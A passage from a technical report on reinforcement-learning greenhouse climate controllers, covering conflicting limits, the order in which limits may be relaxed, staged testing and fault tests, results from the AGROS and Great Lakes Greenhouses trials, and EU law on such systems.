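| Lamps at 45%, screen 75% closed | 20.0 °C | 84% | 74% | 31 W/m² | Keeps every limit |
| Lamps off, screen 75% closed | 18.0 °C | 85% | Not required | 52 W/m² | Keeps every limit |

The three limits cannot all hold at full lamp power. The last two rows show that they can all hold if the lamps are dimmed or off, so keeping the lamps at full power is a fourth requirement in the conflict, though nobody wrote it down as a limit.

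Software can find such a conflict by removing one requirement at a time. If the rest still conflict, the removed requirement stays out. If an action becomes possible, the requirement goes back in. Here the humidity cap stays out, because the house is too warm even without it. Full lamp power, the light rule and the temperature cap remain, and relaxing any one of them makes an action possible. A list as long as the chiller plant's 83 limits would take 83 checks.

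The conflict disappears on colder nights, because the roof loses more heat and the outdoor air is drier. Under the same assumptions, all the limits can be met at full lamp power when it is below about 8 °C outside. That temperature depends heavily on how much air gets past the screen, which a grower would have to measure.

Rose growers near Waddinxveen have met this conflict in practice. In July 2024, AAB Nederland asked for permission for the grower Porta Nova to screen less in the late night, depending on the outdoor temperature. Lamps in the two greenhouse sections gave about 11,000 and 10,000 lux, so the 74% rule applied. The requested levels and their hours match the following temperatures:

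| Outdoor temperature | Light held back | Late-night hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C or below | At least 74% | 666 |
| 5 to 14 °C | At least 30% | 958 |
| Above 14 °C | At least 10% | 81 |

Porta Nova could therefore meet the standard rule in only 39% of its 1,705 late-night hours, or about 665 hours. This was still better than under its 2021 permission, when the figure was 373 or 427 hours, depending on which of the report's two tables is right. The regulator, ODMH, agreed to set different percentages from 1 September 2024 to 1 May 2027. AAB Nederland (2024) made a similar request for another rose grower, Marjoland.

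The case for an exception was mainly about disease. AAB Nederland quotes a 2012 study by Wageningen researchers in which roses grown under the light rules had more mildew and needed 14% more fungicide treatments. AAB was working for the grower, Porta Nova, which has since installed fans and cooling that allow more screening than in that study, so 14% is probably too high for its greenhouse. Some increase is still credible, because a closed screen holds moisture in.

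Better equipment can remove the conflict. From April 2016 to June 2017, researchers grew roses under LED lamps, which give off less heat for the same light, and cooled the air with heat exchangers. Kas als Energiebron's *LED sleutel in roos naar energiezuinig telen zonder lichtuitstoot* lists ending light emission among the trial's goals, which would also end the need for exceptions. Seven years later, AAB Nederland reported that trials with LED lamps alone had not produced roses of the intended quality, and the grower Porta Nova had replaced only some of its lamps.

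Some light rules include an exception. A 2011 local plan, *Lichtreductienormen bestemmingsplan Sexbierum*, required growers to use screens as much as possible without causing problems for the crop. It also capped gaps in the screens at 2.5% of the glass area for certain lighting levels. Software can check the 2.5% limit, but a grower has to judge what counts as a problem for the crop. A controller should receive only the number, and a person should decide when the exception applies.

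### Which limit to relax first

When limits conflict, the controller needs an order in which to give them up. The order below is based on who would be harmed and whether the harm could be undone.

| Order | What gives way | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment use that only raises yield | Learned controller | Dim the lamps, stop CO2 dosing |
| 2 | Soft limits whose harm passes quickly | Learned controller, at a stated price | Air at 22.6 °C for one night |
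| 3 | Soft limits whose harm adds up | Learned controller, within a weekly budget | Two hours above the humidity cap |
| 4 | Limits on equipment wear | Process computer | One extra boiler start |
| 5 | Hard limits that protect only the crop | Grower and crop adviser, in advance | Lower frost trigger for a hardier crop |
| 6 | Legal limits on nuisance | The authority, in writing | Less screening on mild nights |
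| 7 | Limits that protect people or the building | Nobody during operation | CO2, storm and snow rules |

The software may not go past the fourth row. If it still finds no permitted action, it hands control to the fallback mode and alerts the grower.

The order of the first two rows can be reversed. A warm night does little harm to tomatoes, so a grower might reasonably accept 22.6 °C to keep the lamps at full power when prices are high.

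The light rule must be a hard limit. If it were a soft limit, the controller would open the screen on any night when the extra tomatoes were worth more than the penalty. The process computer can prevent this by turning the lamps off whenever the screen is less than 75% closed in the late night. The same rule turns the lamps off when snow requires a fully open screen.

An optimiser can follow the order strictly by solving the problem in stages. It first finds the smallest possible breach of the most important soft limit, which is often zero. It then holds that result fixed while minimising the breach of the next limit, continues down the list, and optimises profit last. This takes several optimisations per decision, which is feasible when each takes about a second and the controller has five or 15 minutes. The method also rules out trades that a grower might welcome, such as a tiny breach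 for a large gain, so it suits the third and fourth rows better than the second.

### Changing a limit

Each limit needs an owner and a written record of its value, unit, sensor, time span, reason and review date. Without the reason, nobody can tell years later whether a vent limit protects the motor, the crop or the neighbours. A change can then follow these steps:

1. The grower records what happened, including the readings and the state of the crop, and decides which of the seven errors it suggests.
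2. Somebody checks the sensor against an independent one before anyone changes the number.
3. The owner of the limit approves the new value. For a storm trigger this is the builder or insurer, and for the light rule it is the authority.
4. The grower changes one limit at a time, by no more than the problem requires.
5. The software goes through the past year's weather hour by hour and checks that at least one permitted action remains in each, particularly on mild, damp nights and in storms.
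6. Staff update every copy of the limit, including those in the process computer, the safety filter, the learned controller and the fallback settings.
7. The grower saves the old value and sets a date to review the new one.

Tightening a limit in an emergency should be quicker. Any trained worker could lower the CO2 trigger at once and get approval the next day. The conflict check still has to follow soon, because a tighter limit can leave the controller with no permitted action when the weather changes.

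A loosened limit should always have an end date, as Porta Nova's permission does. Unless ODMH renews that permission, the standard 74% will apply again when the lighting season starts in September 2027, and running a controller that still uses the looser limit would be illegal from the first mild night.

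## Testing and approving a system before it runs a crop

Growers should first test a new controller where no crop depends on it. CISA advises operators to start on equipment built for testing, where a simple simulation lets them try many versions quickly, then move to realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only after that to production. Growers can do this in six steps. The numbers in the table are suggestions.

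| Step | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|
| 1. Simulation with varied parameters and weather | Every limit has an owner, a value and a sensor |
| 2. Replay on past data | In simulation, the controller breached no hard limit that the ordinary rules would have kept |
| 3. Running beside the grower without control | On past data, every command was in range and 95% of one-hour temperature predictions were within 1 °C |
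| 4. Recommendations | Over four weeks, 99% of new settings arrived on time and the grower understood every large disagreement |
| 5. One compartment | Two weeks without an unsafe recommendation, and a pass in every fault test |
| 6. The whole site | One full crop, including frost, with breaches no longer or deeper than under the ordinary rules |

### Simulation and replay

The simulated greenhouse should differ from the one the controller trained in, and each difference should last for the whole crop, as a leaky roof would. If the lettuce house loses 30% more heat than expected, full heating can keep it only 18.9 °C above the outdoor temperature, so at −10 °C outside it settles at 8.9 °C whichever controller is running. The test should therefore compare the controller with the ordinary rules in the same simulated house instead of requiring that it never breach a limit. The weather should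 include the coldest, stormiest and dampest weeks of the past ten years, with the forecasts issued at the time.

Simulations need to vary assumptions about the crop too. In *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, Dieleman, Elings and colleagues give an example from AGROS, the 2023 cucumber trial at Wageningen. A mole of lamp light (a count of the photons that plants can use) cost 4.4 cents at peak electricity prices. The cucumber grown from it was worth 3.6 cents if the yield was 21 grams and 4.3 cents if it was 25 grams. One controller assumed 21 grams and ran the lamps at half power during many peak hours, while the growers assumed 25 and kept them on. A simulation that varied only the weather would not show how much the lighting depended on this assumption.

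Replay feeds the controller recorded sensor data and stores the commands it would have sent. The records should come from periods the developers did not use for training, and should include known sensor faults. Replay is good at finding wrong units, missing values and out-of-range commands. It can also test whether the controller's model, given the vent and heating positions the grower actually used, predicts the temperature that followed.

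But replay can't show how the controller's own decisions would have changed the climate. Suppose it would have turned the heating down at midnight. The record for 1 am still shows a warm greenhouse because the grower kept heating, so the controller bases its next decision on the temperature the grower maintained. Replay would therefore miss a slow drift towards a dangerous temperature that the controller would have caused.

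### From live data to the whole site

Running the controller alongside the grower has the same weakness, but it adds live data and real network delays. The controller calculates settings every five minutes, and the process computer ignores them. The log should record which settings arrived late and which the safety filter would have changed. For the nights when the controller's settings differed most from the grower's, the developer can simulate the following hours with the controller's commands.

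Once the controller starts making recommendations, its decisions can affect the crop, but only if a grower accepts them. Tran lists a recommendation mode among the safety mechanisms planned for Great Lakes Greenhouses, along with manual override and real-time monitoring. The record has to include rejected recommendations, because if a grower screens out the dangerous ones, the accepted ones alone would make the controller look safer than it is.

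The first compartment under the learned controller should run next to one with the same crop, planting date and equipment under the ordinary rules. The two controllers can swap compartments for the next crop, in case one compartment loses more heat than the other and skews the comparison. The learned controller's permitted ranges start narrow and widen as its operating record grows, and somebody stays on site for the first frosty nights.

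A trial in one compartment doesn't test whether shared equipment can supply every compartment at once. The lamps in a 96 m² trial compartment draw only about a hundredth of the power of those in a full hectare. If every compartment responds to the same hour of cheap electricity, all the lamps switch on together. A boiler that easily heats one compartment may fall short when all of them need full heating. Growers should therefore add compartments one at a time and compare the total load with the site's capacity after each addition.

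A new version of the software starts again at the first step of testing. Simulation, replay and the fault tests take only days, so there is little reason to skip them. The live steps can be shorter if the change is small.

### Six fault tests

Fault tests are safest when first run on a spare process computer connected to a simulated greenhouse. After checking the hardwired interlocks, the tester can repeat most of the tests in the real greenhouse on a mild afternoon, with somebody at the manual switches. The pass criteria below use the example settings from earlier sections.

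| Fault | How to create it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sensor | Unplug one of the two air thermometers | Alarm within five minutes, and control continues on the other thermometer |
| Frozen reading | Before sunrise, make one thermometer repeat its last value | Fallback starts once the two have differed by 2 °C for 15 minutes |
| Lost network | Pull out the cable | Fallback starts within 16 minutes, and the controller returns only after 30 minutes of valid settings |
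| Out-of-range setpoint | Send heating lines of 185 °C, 1.85 °C and "not a number" | The process computer rejects all three, keeps the last accepted value and alerts the grower |
| Infeasible limits | In the simulator, require 10 °C inside on a −20 °C night | Full heating, shut vents and an alarm, instead of an error or old settings |
| Fallback on a cold night | At 0 °C outside, set the heating line to 10 °C and stop the controller | Air stays above 11 °C and is back at 15 °C within 90 minutes |

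The first test should cover every sensor the controller uses. For instance, if the tester unplugs the only CO2 sensor, CO2 dosing should stop. The tester should try infeasible limits only in the simulator, because changing the real limits, even briefly, could leave the crop unprotected.

The last test is the most demanding, and its expected result follows from the heat balance. Suppose the lettuce house is at 16 °C when the controller stops. The air is above the heating line, so the heating stays off. The watchdog takes 16 minutes to react, and the boiler needs another 10 to deliver heat. By then the air has fallen to 11.7 °C. Full heating brings it back to 15 °C in about 25 minutes.

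If the fallback never starts, the air settles at about 8 °C, so the tester should turn the heating on by hand at 10 °C.

The test can also expose a fallback that works but is too slow. Raising the heating line gradually suits a greenhouse whose heating is already running, but here the heating is off. If the line started at the air temperature and rose by 0.5 °C every ten minutes, the air would dip to about 10.3 °C and need more than two and a half hours to reach 15 °C again.

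The test doesn't have to take place on the coldest night of the year, because the cooling formula can scale the result to a colder night. If the air fell to 10.9 °C instead of 11.7 °C in those 26 minutes, the house would fail the test, and the ratio C / H in the formula would be 68 minutes instead of 82. On a −10 °C night, the air would then cool from 16 °C to 7.7 °C after the same failure before the heat arrived.

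### The AGROS cucumber trial

The AGROS trial compared three ways of controlling a cucumber crop from 11 January to 11 May 2023, each in an identical 96 m² compartment in Bleiswijk, the Netherlands. Experienced growers ran the first compartment, a reinforcement learning controller ran the second, and a digital twin ran the third. The digital twin simulated the greenhouse and crop under different strategies and chose the most profitable one.

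| | Growers | RL | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber per mole of light | 24.5 g | 22.2 g | 20.1 g |
| Spending on heat, electricity and CO2 | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Profit after those costs | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Daily average temperature | Close to plan | Wider range | Wider range |

The growers harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, against 94 in their plan. Their lead in profit depends partly on prices set during the energy crisis of late 2022, when the researchers chose a high cucumber price, €0.65 for a class A fruit, to match expensive energy. Because the growers spent and harvested the most, a lower cucumber price would have narrowed their lead and could have reversed it.

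Each method had only one compartment, so it is also hard to say why the growers did better. Dieleman and colleagues suggest that larger temperature swings may have made the two controllers' crops use light less efficiently. The growers could also do things that neither controller did, such as run the fogging system and pick leaves from the top of the plants.

People did a good deal of the work in the automatic compartments. The RL compartment used the growers' settings for its first three weeks and followed a fixed plan for fruit pruning. In their final report on the trial, Dieleman and colleagues say that crop management still relied on manual measurements so that a system failure could not disrupt it. For the same reason, a person entered the share of irrigation water that drained away. These precautions were sensible with a live crop, but they mean the trial did not test how the controllers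 would perform if those measurements failed.

Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* shows that an RL controller can manage the climate for a productive crop. But the trial covered one crop in one small compartment, which is too little evidence for the claim in the researchers' presentation that autonomous control is "ready to be used".

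### Great Lakes Greenhouses

Koidra's trials at Great Lakes Greenhouses each compared a zone run by its software with one run by the growers.

| Trial | Growing period | Software | Growers' yield | Software's yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic eggplants | 19 April to 25 October 2022, both zones | Expert system | 17.06 kg/m² | 21.93 kg/m² | +28.5% |
| Mini-cucumbers | 18 July to 18 October 2022, both zones | RL | 13.7 kg/m² | 15.9 kg/m² | +16.1% |
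| Mini-cucumbers | Growers: 17 October to 16 December 2024. Software: 8 November 2024 to 9 January 2025 | RL | 8.69 kg/m² | 7.55 kg/m² | −13% |

The first two trials are more convincing because the two zones in each had the same weather and lighting. The gains are large, but each comes from a single pair of zones, and the figures come from the software's developer. The eggplant trial used the expert system, so its result isn't evidence about RL. For a 2022 cucumber trial at the same company, HortiDaily's *Streamlining data to boost energy efficiency and yield* gives a gain of 19.6%. Tran's final report gives 16.1%, which is the better figure because the report also includes the yields it is based on.

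In the third trial, the company planted the software's zone later for business reasons. Tran puts the gap at 24 days, but the planting dates are 22 days apart. The later crop grew further into winter and received 56% less sunlight. An independent evaluator and Koidra disagree about what the result means, and Tran's report includes Koidra's rebuttal.

Tran says the evaluator divided the yield by the electricity the lamps used. Tran objects that the crop also grew on sunlight, and instead divides the yield by all the light the crop received. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions. The table uses lamp light as a proxy for electricity.

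| Measure | Growers | Software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per mole of lamp light | 26.8 g | 22.3 g | −17% |
| Yield per mole of all light | 10.2 g | 13.2 g | +29% |

Tran is right that the first measure penalises the zone with less sun, but the second probably favours it. The growers' crop received much of its sunlight in October and early November, when the plants were small and most of the light missed their leaves. Leaves also tend to use dim light more efficiently than bright light. Either effect would raise the later crop's yield per mole even if the same person had run both zones.

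They also disagree about heating. From 8 November to 16 December, when both zones held a crop, the software's zone used 21% less heating energy at a slightly higher temperature (21.8 °C against 21.6 °C). The evaluator questioned the comparison because the crops were at different stages, and Tran replies that the temperatures were nearly the same. The evaluator's doubt is reasonable because the software's plants were younger. They had been in the greenhouse for up to 38 days, and the growers' plants for 22 to 60 days. Smaller plants give off less water, and evaporating 10 grams of water per square metre per hour takes about 7 W/m² of heat. Drying the air takes further heat. The software's vents were open slightly less, which could reflect better control, a younger crop or both.

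Even the size of the claimed gains is uncertain. The report's headline figures for the third trial are 31.9% for yield per unit of light and 24.7% for heating, but its tables give 29.4% and 21.1%. The third trial therefore adds little to the first two. Tran recommends agreeing on the measures with the evaluator while designing future trials. Doing so here would have prevented much of the dispute.

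### What the trials show about safety

A higher yield is weak evidence of safety, because a controller can grow excellent crops for years before it fails. Neither the AGROS final report nor Tran's report gives the number or depth of limit breaches, how often a filter corrected a command, how often the controller lost control, or how long a fallback ran. Tran concludes that autonomous control can safely handle the climate in winter, and observed no disease outbreak caused by high humidity. These results are encouraging, but they come from one winter crop of about two months.

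RL ran three of the crops in these trials, and the reports mention no crop loss. Simple statistics show how little that proves. If n crops in a row survive, the highest loss rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller runs three crops without a loss, we can be 95% confident only that it loses fewer than 63% of crops. Showing with the same confidence that it loses fewer than one in 20 would take 59 crops in a row without a loss, all with a similar controller in similar conditions. No grower can wait that long, so fault tests matter because they create in an afternoon failures that might otherwise take decades to occur.

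The trials do show that a crop can thrive for months while software changes the settings and a process computer operates the equipment. The disconnected sensors at Great Lakes showed that bad readings occur in ordinary use. In AGROS, the crops coped with the wide temperature range under both controllers, but that range is still a concern because it leaves a smaller safety margin if a fault occurs.

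### Safety measures to report

Five measures would make future trials much more informative about safety. The example is an invented 120-day winter crop in which the controller issues a new command every five minutes.

| Measure | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Total hours, longest and deepest breach of each limit, beside the ordinary rules | Night minimum: 14 hours, longest 2 hours, deepest 1.6 °C. Ordinary rules: 11 hours |
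| Filter interventions | Share of commands changed, and the largest change | 410 of 34,560 commands (1.2%), at most 60 W/m² |
| Exits | Number, causes and slowest takeover | Five: four network faults and one sensor, at most 16 minutes |
| Overrides | Number, setting, reason and weather | 12, of which nine closed the vents in frost |
| Time in fallback | Total hours, and hours in difficult weather | 61 of 2,880 hours (2.1%), but 40 of 300 freezing hours (13%) |

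This controller was in charge for almost 98% of the crop but not for 13% of the freezing hours. The overrides suggest this was because growers did not trust it to control the vents in frost.

A trial report should also count the hours when sensor readings were missing. Otherwise, the hours when a thermometer was broken would appear to have no breaches.

### European law as of December 2026

Two laws matter most for a learned climate controller in the European Union, and how they apply depends mainly on whether the controller protects people or only improves performance.

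The first is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two of these are machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function, and machinery that contains such components.

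A controller that only chooses heating lines would not normally fall into these categories. Neither would a fixed storm rule, because it does not learn. A learned system that decides when the CO2 level is safe for workers might fall into them. Keeping machine learning out of the hard limits therefore simplifies both the legal position and the engineering. A manufacturer should still check which parts of the greenhouse, such as motorised vents and screens, count as machinery.

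The second law is the AI Act, which puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Companies that provide or use AI must support their staff's understanding of it |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and deadline for matching rules on machinery |

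The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Ordinary greenhouse climate control does not fit any of these. A nursery whose CHP supplies heat or electricity to others should take advice on whether it falls under the critical-infrastructure category.

A controller could also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation and automation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A controller that sends setpoints to a process computer with independent interlocks has a good case for exclusion, while one that operates a CO2 valve with no independent interlock does not. The law's treatment of a failure that only freezes the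 crop is less clear, because the definition of a safety component also mentions danger to property.

The amendment moves most of the AI duties for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally face the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A grower should ask the vendor whether retraining the controller would count as such a change.

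### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies has useful advice on contracts, though it does not bind an ordinary greenhouse. The vendor should explain what AI the product contains, report any sign that it can act inappropriately, and let the operator switch the AI features off. The operator should also ask whether the product can run on site without a permanent internet connection.

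CISA also recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop. A greenhouse can follow this advice only in part, because a grower can't approve new settings every five minutes. The grower can approve the permitted ranges and each day's plan, and the process computer can hold the controller to both between approvals.
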